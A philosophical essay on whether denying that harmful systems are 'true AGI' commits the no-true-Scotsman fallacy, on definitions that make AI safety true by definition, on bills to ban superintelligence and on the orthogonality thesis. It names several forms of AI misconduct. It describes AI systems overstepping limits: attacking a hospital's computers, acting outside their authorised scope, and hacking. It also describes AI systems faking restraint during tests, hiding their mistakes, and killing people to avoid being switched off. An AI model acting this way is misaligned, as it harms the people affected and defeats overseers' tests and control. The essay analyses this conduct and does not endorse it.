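Love of All Wisdom, a philosophy blog, gives an example in which the same wording seems sound. Someone says that all fish breathe through gills rather than lungs. A friend objects that whales are fish and breathe through lungs. The first speaker replies that whales look like fish but aren't truly fish. According to the blog, this reply is a fallacy if the speaker changed his definition to escape the objection, but not if he already had a different definition in mind.

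The whale example also depends on the reason for excluding whales. The speaker's stated reason is that they have lungs, which is exactly what made them a counterexample. If this were the only reason, he would be in the same position as the man with the porridge. But zoologists have other reasons, such as that whales feed their young on milk and descend from land mammals. Some lungfish, by contrast, get most of their oxygen through lungs but are fish in other respects, so zoologists still call them fish and accept that the generalisation about gills has exceptions.

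Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a True Fallacy?*, argues that context helps explain why the move isn't always fallacious. It matters what the speaker meant and whether the conversation is about how to classify something. In *Arguing About Religious Identity and the No True Scotsman Fallacy* (2017), he suggests that people often think of a group through an ideal example rather than a strict rule of membership. Someone who says that no true Christian would torture a prisoner may have had an exemplary Christian in mind all along, and may add "true" only to make this clear.

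This is a good reason not to accuse people of the fallacy too quickly, but it probably doesn't excuse Flew's patriot. He made his claim after reading about a crime in England, so he was presumably comparing the Scots with the English. If he meant only exemplary Scots, the comparison fails, because no exemplary Englishman would commit the crime either.

### Four tests

These examples suggest four questions to ask when someone denies that a troublesome system is AGI:

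- Did the speaker state the condition before the counterexample appeared?
- Is there a reason for the condition other than the need to exclude the counterexample?
- Does the speaker apply the condition evenly, to welcome cases as well as embarrassing ones?
- If the speaker has changed the meaning of the word, has he withdrawn the old claim?

Whether a speaker commits the fallacy depends mainly on when the condition became part of the claim and whether the speaker withdrew the original claim. If the condition was part of the meaning from the start, the supposed counterexample never refuted the claim, so there is nothing to withdraw. If the speaker added the condition later, he can still avoid the fallacy by admitting that his earlier claim was false.

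The other two questions help when the record is unclear, for example when someone insists that he always had restraint in mind but never mentioned it. His claim is easier to believe if he has an independent reason for including restraint. The columnist David Goldman accused political scientists of separating "mature" democracies from "emerging" ones to protect the claim that democracies don't fight one another. Historians could test the revised claim if "mature" meant having had free elections for fifty years, but not if it meant never starting wars with democracies, because the claim would then be true by definition.

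Applying a condition to one system but not another suggests that the speaker adopted it for convenience. Suppose someone agreed with OpenAI's president that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but now denies that GPT-6.1 Astra is, because the later model strayed outside its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra also did this in the AISI simulation, so the speaker needs to explain why it disqualifies only the later model.

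### Two speakers and one attack

At a public meeting, Owen says that no AGI would ever attack people, and he defines AGI as any system that can do nearly all expert mental work. Two years later, a system that fits this definition shuts down a hospital's computers to free up processing power for its own task, and patients die. When a journalist reminds Owen of his claim, he replies that the system wasn't true AGI, because a truly intelligent machine would have cared about the patients.

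Owen commits the fallacy. The system met the definition he gave at the meeting, which didn't mention caring, and he hasn't withdrawn his claim. His new condition might be defensible, but he offers no argument for it. If he also spent those two years praising the system's medical discoveries as the work of AGI, he is applying the condition unevenly. He could have said that he was wrong, that some AGIs do attack people, and that he now thinks we should save the name for machines that don't. That would at least have taught his listeners something about highly capable systems.

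Ruth speaks at the same meeting and also says no AGI would attack people. But she has already published a definition that requires both expert-level ability and restraint, because she wants a name for machines that a hospital could safely license. When the system made its medical discoveries, she declined to call it AGI because nobody had tested its restraint. After the attack, she says it was never AGI.

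Her reply isn't a no-true-Scotsman move, though it sounds almost the same as Owen's. Her claim covered only systems that are both capable and restrained, so an unrestrained system's attack on the hospital didn't refute it. Someone who accuses her of the fallacy is judging her sentence by Owen's definition. *Dissolving Scotsmen* warns that the accuser is often the one confusing two meanings in this way.

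Ruth's claim may have other faults. It may be true by definition, and so uninformative. Most of the audience probably understood "AGI" in Owen's sense, and if she knew this and didn't explain what she meant, she misled them. She would also be equivocating if she then argued that the city needn't prepare for attacks by very capable machines, since that conclusion requires Owen's version of the claim.

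Ruth would also do better to require that a system tend not to attack people than that it never attack anyone, since testers can at least estimate a tendency while the system is running. The Fallacy Files criticises a similar absolute claim by Alcoholics Anonymous, that no real alcoholic ever recovers control of his drinking. Since any drinker might recover control later, nobody could be sure that someone was an alcoholic until he died. Likewise, if AGI must never attack anyone, nobody could be sure that a system was AGI until its owners had shut it down permanently.

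### The charge against Loosemore

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore faced this accusation for arguing that some imagined AI disasters make no sense. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a superintelligent machine whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness. The machine decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they agree or not.

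Loosemore thinks such a machine would contain a contradiction. It would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it often has to cut calculations short. When its programmers objected that the drip plan came from a design error, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. But the scenario requires it to carry on as if its conclusions could not be mistaken, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a superintelligent machine would notice the conflict and redesign itself, probably becoming safe as a result.

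Loosemore posted a version of the paper on the forum LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. A commenter said it sounded "suspiciously close" to a no-true-Scotsman argument, and asked whether Loosemore would dismiss a catastrophe, if one happened, as the work of something that was "not a true AI".

Loosemore replied that the charge applies only when someone invents a distinction just to save his argument. Suppose one person claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, and another answers that no true sea slug would do that. The second person isn't committing a fallacy, because sea slugs are too small and soft-mouthed to bite through bone. Loosemore said he had likewise examined the imagined machine and found that it could not work as described. The commenter accepted this, but still wondered whether Loosemore was stretching the meaning of "intelligence" too far.

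Loosemore was right about the main charge. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so he had no counterexample to exclude, and his reason for his view didn't depend on wanting the disasters to be impossible. His comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because biologists have examined many sea slugs and nobody had examined a superintelligence. He made the same objection to his opponents, saying that there were no human-level examples of the logic-based machines they worried about, and that this was a poor basis for claims about inevitable behaviour. The lack of examples is an equally poor basis for his own prediction that such a machine would repair itself.

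Loosemore may also be holding machines to a stricter standard than people. A compulsive gambler can know that his judgement about the next bet is unreliable and place the bet anyway. Yet Loosemore counts all the roughly seven billion people then alive as examples of the flexible kind of intelligence he favours, so he evidently doesn't think such a contradiction rules out intelligence.

The commenter was right to ask about a future catastrophe, because an answer would have committed Loosemore in advance. Loosemore explained why he thought the scenario incoherent, but didn't describe anything that would persuade him he was wrong. The question is less hypothetical now that GPT-6 Astra has reportedly taken actions it had judged out of bounds. A defender of Loosemore could fairly say that Astra is neither superintelligent nor built as he recommended. But to avoid Owen's mistake, the defender should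 specify which future systems would count.

Furcas objected to the argument itself in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore was criticising, doesn't believe the doctrine. According to Furcas, Yudkowsky thinks the machine would listen to its programmers and understand that they regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because its goal was to maximise happiness as the code defined it, not to do what they had meant. Loosemore replied that Steve Omohundro, another of his targets, had readily agreed at a workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. This is Loosemore's own report of one conversation, and it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. If Furcas was right, the machine needn't contradict itself, because it could admit that its beliefs were fallible and still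 have a goal that its makers regretted giving it.

Loosemore also accused his opponents of redefining intelligence. He said Legg and Hutter had tried to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of the word, and that their definition allowed people to call the nanny machine intelligent. Their definition isn't a no-true-Scotsman move either, since they published it in advance, gave reasons for it and weren't using it to rescue a refuted claim. Loosemore argues more convincingly that a technical definition should replace an ordinary one only if it makes the ordinary one clearer. This is close to Aberdein's demand that anyone who gives a word a new meaning should justify keeping the word.

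### Moved goalposts and "genuine" intelligence

Arguments about capability can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a sceptic says that only an intelligent machine could write a good essay about a poem it had never seen. When a machine writes one, he says it isn't genuinely intelligent because it has never been in love. This is called moving the goalposts. The "AI effect" is the broader pattern in which people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as many did with chess.

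Changing a requirement can be reasonable if it was only meant as evidence of general intelligence. A doctor who finds that healthy people keep testing positive for a disease will stop trusting the test, but won't change her mind about what the disease is. Similarly, someone who thought grandmaster chess required general intelligence could learn from Deep Blue that it doesn't, though he should admit he was wrong about chess. The AI effect also doesn't prove that any particular person has been evasive. If one critic asked for good chess in 1970 and another asked for good poetry in 2020, neither has changed their own requirement.

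A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) openly changed their requirements for human-level AI. They were less optimistic about it than the *Nature* commentary, but said that some familiar objections no longer seemed "probative". They thought the better objections concerned emotional understanding, the role of a body in learning, and the lack of individual lived experience. This isn't a no-true-Scotsman move, because the commenter gave up the old objections before relying on the new ones. But if someone did this after every new model, we could reasonably wonder whether any result would satisfy them.

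The philosopher Edward Feser, by contrast, has kept the same requirement for years. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, he says that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. In people, skill in mathematics or language is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself. He compares this with water, which is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, although other substances can be clear and liquid too. He argues that computer programs respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so a better program can only be a better imitation, just as a stage magician who improves his tricks gets no closer to real magic.

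Feser said this before today's chatbots existed. Mind Matters (2019) quotes an essay in which he compares a computer to a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. He says that, apart from its designers' intentions, the machine is just sticks moving around, and that an electronic computer has no more intelligence than a toaster. His reason for the requirement also doesn't depend on any particular model, so he hasn't changed his standard to exclude newer systems.

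He is less consistent about what counts as evidence. Mind Matters also quotes a 2019 article in which he relays another writer's example of a computer that scans a story for the word "betrayal" and misses the theme if the word isn't there. This is supposed to show that the computer only simulates understanding. In 2026 Feser again says that such failures reveal a lack of understanding, but that fixing them would produce only a more convincing simulation. If missing the betrayal is evidence that a machine doesn't understand, spotting it should be at least weak evidence that it does. Feser could reply that his argument is about how computers work and that the failures only illustrate it, but then he shouldn't say that they reveal a lack of understanding.

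One of Feser's readers asked whether there is any specific behaviour that computers will never show because it requires intelligence. Another answered that Feser's point doesn't depend on how good the imitation gets. If that is right, he can't be accused of changing his requirement when machines meet it, because no performance could meet it. This isn't a fallacy, but it means his claim that AI lacks intelligence doesn't help us predict what AI will do.

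Enthusiasts can also shift the definition of AGI, making it easier to meet. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, criticises the investment firm Sequoia for defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Briggs points out that even a straight line fitted to data can, loosely speaking, figure out an answer for a new input. Sequoia could reply that it also expects background knowledge, reasoning and the ability to try again after an approach fails, which a straight line doesn't have. The firm admits its definition is imprecise and says it cares more about whether a system gets things done than about how.

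Setting a low bar for AGI isn't dishonest in itself. But suppose an investor had predicted that AGI, meaning a system that could replace most workers, would arrive by 2026. If no such system appeared and he announced that AGI had arrived because software agents could now figure things out, he would be rescuing a failed prediction by widening the meaning of "AGI", much as Flew's patriot rescues his claim by narrowing the meaning of "Scotsman". We can't tell from Sequoia's definition alone whether the firm has done this. We would also need to know what it had previously predicted and what it had meant by "AGI" at the time.

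Briggs suggests that critics such as Feser and himself should agree with AI's promoters on a practical test for AGI. If both sides agreed to the test before seeing the results, it would be easy to notice if anyone later changed the requirements. But Briggs also approvingly quotes Feser's argument that the Turing test can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. Feser would presumably say the same about any other performance test, so he could accept Briggs's test as a measure of what machines can do, but not of whether they are intelligent.

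## When "AGI is safe" is true by definition

Because Ruth's definition of AGI requires restraint, it may guarantee her claim that no AGI would attack people, whatever highly capable systems are like. The argument is short:

1. An AGI is a system that is highly capable and has good values.
2. A system with good values is safe.
3. Therefore, every AGI is safe.

Step 1 is a definition. If having good values includes not harming people, step 2 also follows from the meaning of the words, so the conclusion is true by definition. Let $C$ stand for "is highly capable", $V$ for "has good values" and $S$ for "is safe". The conclusion is then

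$$\forall x\,\big((C(x) \land V(x)) \rightarrow S(x)\big),$$

or "any system that is highly capable and has good values is safe". Most listeners want to know something else:

$$\forall x\,\big(C(x) \rightarrow S(x)\big),$$

or "any highly capable system is safe". The first formula doesn't imply the second, because it covers only those capable systems that also have good values. It would be true if every capable system had good values, and equally true if one in a thousand did. It would even be true if none did, just as every unicorn in London Zoo is in excellent health.

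A definition can't close the gap between the two formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a rule for stipulative definitions called conservativeness. If a sentence doesn't contain the defined word, the definition shouldn't let us prove it unless we could already prove it without the definition. "Every highly capable system is safe" doesn't contain the word "AGI", so if we couldn't prove it before defining AGI, defining AGI won't help.

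### The substitution test

You can quickly test whether a claim about AGI depends on the values condition by replacing "AGI" with the capability condition alone and checking whether the reasons for the claim still support it.

Substituting a capability definition for "AGI" turns "No AGI would attack a hospital" into "No system that can do nearly all expert mental work would attack a hospital". Ruth's reason for the original claim was that restraint is part of what she means by AGI, which doesn't support the new one. She would need evidence about how capable systems behave. The same substitution leaves "AGI will put many accountants out of work" with about as much support as before, because whether accountants lose their jobs depends mainly on what the systems can do.

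In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel used a similar method on Michel Foucault. Foucault wrote that "truth is already power", and he also defined "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced each "truth" in the passage with that definition, which turned the startling claims about truth into mundane remarks about how institutions produce statements.

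Shackel replaced the term with its whole definition. Doing this with "Every AGI is safe" gives "Every highly capable system with good values is safe", which makes it obvious that the claim is trivial. Replacing "AGI" with only the capability condition gives "Every highly capable system is safe", which the speaker would have to prove to reassure people about capable systems in general.

A claim that fails the substitution test may still be true, since the test shows only that the speaker hasn't supported it. The test is meant for claims that someone uses to draw a conclusion about highly capable systems as a whole. It would be unfair to apply it to "A hospital may license an AGI to work unsupervised", which would be reckless if it covered System B, because Ruth intends it to cover only systems like A.

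### A hundred capable systems

Suppose there are 100 highly capable systems. Eighty meet the values condition and are harmless. The other 20 don't meet it, and five of them do serious harm. Under the values-based definition, only the first 80 are AGIs, so no AGI does any harm. But 5% of all the highly capable systems do serious harm, including a quarter of the 20 that the definition excludes.

The claim that every AGI is safe would still be true if the figures were much worse. If only 20 of the 100 systems met the values condition, and a quarter of the other 80 did serious harm, then 20% of highly capable systems would be harmful, but none of the harmful ones would count as AGI.

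So far, the example has assumed that people can tell which systems meet the condition. In practice they would have to use a test. Suppose that the test correctly passes all 80 systems with good values but also passes two of the other 20, chosen at random. Since five of those 20 are harmful, the two that slip through include, on average,

$$2 \times \frac{5}{20} = 0.5$$

harmful systems. The label "AGI" now covers 82 systems, of which about 0.6% do serious harm.

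| Group | Systems | Harmful systems, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All highly capable systems | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Meet the values condition | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Don't meet it | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Pass the test | 82 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Fail the test | 18 | 4.5 | 25% |

An average of half a harmful system means that there is usually none but sometimes one or two, with about a 45% chance of at least one. It is also optimistic to assume that the two systems that slipped through were chosen at random. If the harmful systems were better than the others at hiding their faults, both might be harmful, and the share would be 2.4%.

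Every AGI is still safe in the strict sense, because the two systems that passed the test without having good values don't meet the definition. But nobody knows which two they are. A hospital can only order a system that has passed the test, and how often those systems do harm is an empirical question. If one of them kills a patient, its maker could truthfully say that it was never an AGI, and could pass all four tests for ad hoc redefinition, even though the hospital had relied on the label.

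### Using the trivial claim to support the substantive one

A claim that is true by definition is harmless until someone uses it to support a claim about the world, such as that a city needn't prepare for attacks by highly capable machines.

One way to make this mistake is by equivocation, or using a word in two senses within one argument. For example:

- Every AGI is safe.
- This system is an AGI, since it can do nearly all expert mental work.
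- Therefore, this system is safe.

The first line is true by definition only if a system must have good values to count as AGI, while the second gives a good reason only if ability is enough. A speaker who keeps to the values-based definition needs evidence that this system has good values, and one who keeps to the capability definition needs evidence that capable systems are safe. Switching between the definitions makes it seem that neither kind of evidence is needed. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the same criticism of a well-known argument that AI is dangerous, which they say uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

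Shackel named a related trick after a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte when attackers pressed them hard, and returned when the attackers gave up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is a bold claim people want to make, and the motte is a dull one they can defend.

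*All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a Slate Star Codex post by a blogger who helped to popularise the idea, uses the example "reality is socially constructed". The motte is that we see the world through our society's categories, so people from two cultures might disagree about whether a bluish-green object is blue or green. The bailey, in Shackel's account, is that no world exists independently of human beings.

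Suppose the head of an AI company tells investors that AGI will be safe, so new regulation is unnecessary. When a reporter asks her about System B, she replies that by "AGI" she means a system with sound values as well as great ability. The next month, she repeats her original claim to a parliamentary committee. Her bailey, the bold claim, is that highly capable systems will be safe, and her motte, the claim she retreats to, is that highly capable systems with good values will be safe. Unlike Owen, she doesn't need a counterexample to make her retreat, and she returns to the bold claim as soon as nobody is questioning it.

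Her doctrine relies on the ambiguity of "AGI", but other doctrines don't need an ambiguous word, as Shackel points out in a 2014 post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Another company might claim that its models will never break out of a test. When challenged, it might say only that they follow most instructions most of the time. The company would then have swapped a strong claim for a weak one without changing the meaning of any word.

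Shackel says a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims, so strictly speaking it isn't a fallacy, which is a bad argument. Someone commits a fallacy when they use the doctrine to argue badly, most crudely in the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". This distinction matters when different people make the two claims. A company's philosopher might publish a careful paper defending the values-based definition, while its sales staff tell customers that capable systems are safe. Neither would have to contradict themselves. Shackel thinks people who openly support the same doctrine can still be criticised for it. That seems fair to the sales staff if they cite the paper, but it's fair to the philosopher only if she knows how they are using her work and doesn't object.

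Shackel also says that this diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which is too strong if it means that the bold claim must be false. The diagnosis only removes a bad argument for the claim. Highly capable systems might still turn out to be safe because developers learn to train them well, and then the company head would have been right for reasons she never gave. Shackel mentions an old riddle: how many legs does a dog have if you call its tail a leg? The answer is four, because calling the tail a leg doesn't make it one. Similarly, reserving "AGI" for safe systems doesn't change the unsafe ones.

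### What a values-based definition leaves open

Many claims about AGI are still not trivial under a values-based definition. For instance, the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such a system, and developers may find reliable restraint harder to produce than ability. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that such restraint is hard to produce, though not that it's impossible.

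The claim that a restrained system will arrive before an equally capable unrestrained one is also substantive. Whether it is true depends on how much extra work restraint takes and whether developers are willing to do that work while competitors catch up. A company that doesn't care about restraint may finish first if restraint adds a year to a project, but the careful company may have the advantage if unrestrained systems are too unreliable to sell.

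It is also an open question whether anyone can verify a system's values. Ability is hard to fake, because a system that can't prove a theorem won't produce a valid proof by pretending. But a system without restraint can act restrained for as long as a test lasts. The two wrongly passed systems in the example are therefore a more serious problem for a values condition than for a capability condition.

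Finally, good values may not be enough for safety. Suppose a hospital uses a system that is as capable as an expert doctor, cares about its patients and never exceeds its permissions. A clerk accidentally merges the records of two patients with the same name and date of birth, and the merged record omits one patient's penicillin allergy. The system prescribes penicillin to that patient, who dies. The system had good values but was missing a fact, and good doctors have made mistakes for the same reason.

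Something similar could happen in a security test. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes an incident that Meta acknowledged in 2026, in which one of its models hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test and gave the model internet access. The article doesn't establish whether the model knew that its target was real. But a system with excellent values might have done the same damage if its instructions had convinced it that the target was for practice.

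A supporter of the values-based definition could reply that "safe" means only that a system won't do harm deliberately. The claim then holds, but the hospital also wants to avoid accidental deaths. The supporter could instead require more competence. This would prevent many mistakes, but even a very able system can't know about an allergy if nobody has recorded it and the patient is unconscious. A third reply is that a system doesn't really have good values if it ever causes serious harm. This makes the claim trivial again, and, as with requiring that an AGI never attack anyone, nobody could confirm that a system qualified while it was still running. It also implies, implausibly, that a careful doctor who seriously harms a patient because the record was wrong doesn't have good values.

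Good values would still make systems safer. A well-meaning system that realised it had prescribed the wrong drug would report this at once, perhaps in time to save the patient, while one that cared more about its performance record might hide the mistake. This is a good reason to want well-meaning systems, and it depends on how they would behave rather than on how AGI is defined.

### Danger by definition

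People who worry about AI can make the same mistake in the other direction. If someone reserves the word "superintelligence" for the five harmful systems in the example, then every superintelligence does serious harm by definition, even though 95% of systems with the same abilities do none.

This matters because politicians now want to ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would do so. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, similarly defined it in a California Insider article as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, "escape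 human oversight" and upset international stability.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says, "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not". Under Miotti's definition, this is nearly true by definition, since few people would call AI that can compromise national security benign. It is a substantive claim under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* quotes. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and doesn't mention control or harm.

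The campaign also has an argument that passes the substitution test. ControlAI quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says superintelligent AI could cause human extinction because nobody knows how to keep control of AI vastly more capable than people. His reason is about capability, so it doesn't depend on the word "superintelligent". The break-in at Hugging Face gives it some support, because OpenAI failed to contain agents presumably much less capable than the systems he has in mind.

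Kokotajlo's argument isn't conclusive. Researchers might find a way to control such systems, and a system that nobody controls won't necessarily do harm. Parents can't control their grown-up children, but many of those children look after them well. Control isn't enough for safety either, since Gubrud's war machine would be under its government's full control. But if a system had bad values and nobody could stop or correct it, the damage could be permanent. So losing control is a good reason for alarm, even though "uncontrollable" doesn't mean "harmful".

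A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, writes danger into its definition more explicitly. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. To count as "artificial superintelligence", an AI must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
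- It can match or exceed people in most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

An AI with only the first two characteristics wouldn't count, however able it was. It follows from the definition that artificial superintelligence is dangerous.

The best defence of this definition is that the bill doesn't use it as evidence. A developer's duties depend instead on whether it has trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. Such developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay a fine of at least \$1 million a day. One purpose of the programme is to help Congress determine whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable review,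 lists this among the bill's merits.

The bill therefore resembles a law that defines "contaminated water" as water with a harmful amount of lead and orders inspectors to test the taps. Contaminated water is harmful by definition, but people need the test results to know whether their own water is contaminated. I think this defence succeeds. It wouldn't help someone who argued that a particular system must be dangerous because it outperforms people and so is "superintelligent". That argument would equivocate, like the one about the safe AGI.

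Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define the term differently in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A system is superintelligent if it can match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A system can therefore qualify through general ability alone, so it isn't true by definition that every superintelligence could overthrow a government. Systems A and B would both be illegal. If Chen and colleagues are right that existing models have human-level general intelligence, this wording might cover models already on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version from 23 September 2026, under which a system has to exceed people in most domains, not just match them in many.

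A critic could accuse Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar of making a motte-and-bailey argument. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, Casar calls for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control". Hardly anyone would defend building those. But the bill would also ban very capable systems that people might be able to control, which is much more controversial.

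The accusation is mostly unfair, because the same press release openly states that the ban covers systems that surpass human intelligence. Sanders and Casar could also argue that the law should ban all of these systems because nobody can tell in advance which ones are controllable. Speed limits similarly apply to every fast driver, even though most wouldn't crash. Whether such a broad ban is worthwhile depends on how many capable systems would be dangerous, how well tests could identify them and how much good the others would do, rather than on the definition.

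The word acquired another meaning in the same week. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He also said that U.S. government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. About a week later, as Business Today notes, his administration still hadn't defined the new term. If it covers all AI, it includes spam filters, and somebody could consistently agree with Trump about encouraging "superintelligence" and with Sanders about banning it. The two men do disagree, since Trump has dismissed calls to pause the development of advanced AI, but a listener would have to replace the word with what each of them means by it to find out what they disagree about.

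## Whether general intelligence brings good values with it

"AGI would be good" could be a discovery about minds, as "metals conduct electricity" is a discovery about metals, rather than true by definition. It would be a discovery if anything that can reason well about every subject also comes to care about others. System B, which breaks into the forbidden computer, would then be impossible, or would behave better as it became more capable. The definition of AGI wouldn't need a values condition, because only well-meaning systems would meet a high enough standard of capability. Owen, who said that a truly intelligent machine would have cared about the hospital's patients, could have offered this as a prediction and given reasons for it, and the attack on the hospital would then have been evidence against it.

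### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) set out the best-known case against this hopeful view, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, and claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

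Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

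The thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have no desire to act on it. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. This last possibility is the hardest to picture, since a system that plans must have a goal, which looks a lot like a desire.

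Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that, "taken literally, [it] is false". A highly efficient agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay that way, and it is hard to see how it became efficient. An agent also couldn't function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines that people could actually build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

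Armstrong begins with human scientists, whose intelligence seems to have had little effect on their ethics. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and a few scientists did great evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Armstrong argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can presumably build one with any goal a person has had.

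For higher levels of intelligence, Armstrong turns to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score for universal intelligence. AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer chooses, so it can have any goal that a reward can measure. AIXI can't exist, but Armstrong imagines giving it the job of designing a machine that could exist and would share AIXI's goal. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that even AIXI would fail at this job for some goals.

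Another of his arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose a human-level AI has the goal of filling the world with paperclips. It could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that produces the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent system with a pointless goal. If such a system is impossible, then so is the oracle, even though every superintelligent machine must be able to predict consequences.

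Armstrong also considers the possibility that all superintelligent machines built by people would end up with the same few goals. A designer with bad intentions would try to stop a machine from developing good values. For the machines to converge on good values, every such designer would have to fail, including those who anticipated the problem.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. AIXI can't revise the reward it pursues, so it doesn't show what a system that could question its goals would do. The oracle argument assumes that the oracle will answer anyone. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings good values could reply that a machine clever enough to foresee every consequence would also foresee what the paperclip-maker planned to do with its answers, and would refuse to help. The argument from human motives is stronger because it relies on people who have existed. But it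 covers only human-level intelligence, and good values might come with higher intelligence.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis to warn about AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
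2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it might cause our extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if we read each charitably. Line 1 is plausible if "superintelligent" means having much more of the general intelligence that people have. Line 2 is plausible if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. But the conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The table shows what they think happens when the word keeps one meaning throughout.

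| Meaning of "intelligence" | People would lose control | Any goal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Instrumental | Doubtful | Plausible |

They doubt that general intelligence is compatible with every goal, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone raised to care only about making paperclips could realize that this was a strange way to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeded people in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

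They doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would be enough for people to lose control, because a system with nothing else stays inside the problem it was given. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they pose no threat because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it could win more often by seizing the electricity supply. People step outside their tasks all the time. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

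Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could outmanoeuvre humanity would have to think like the general, so they ask why it would never wonder whether the war was worth fighting.

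Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent Go program. People who warn about AI expect the program to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first two realisations but not the third.

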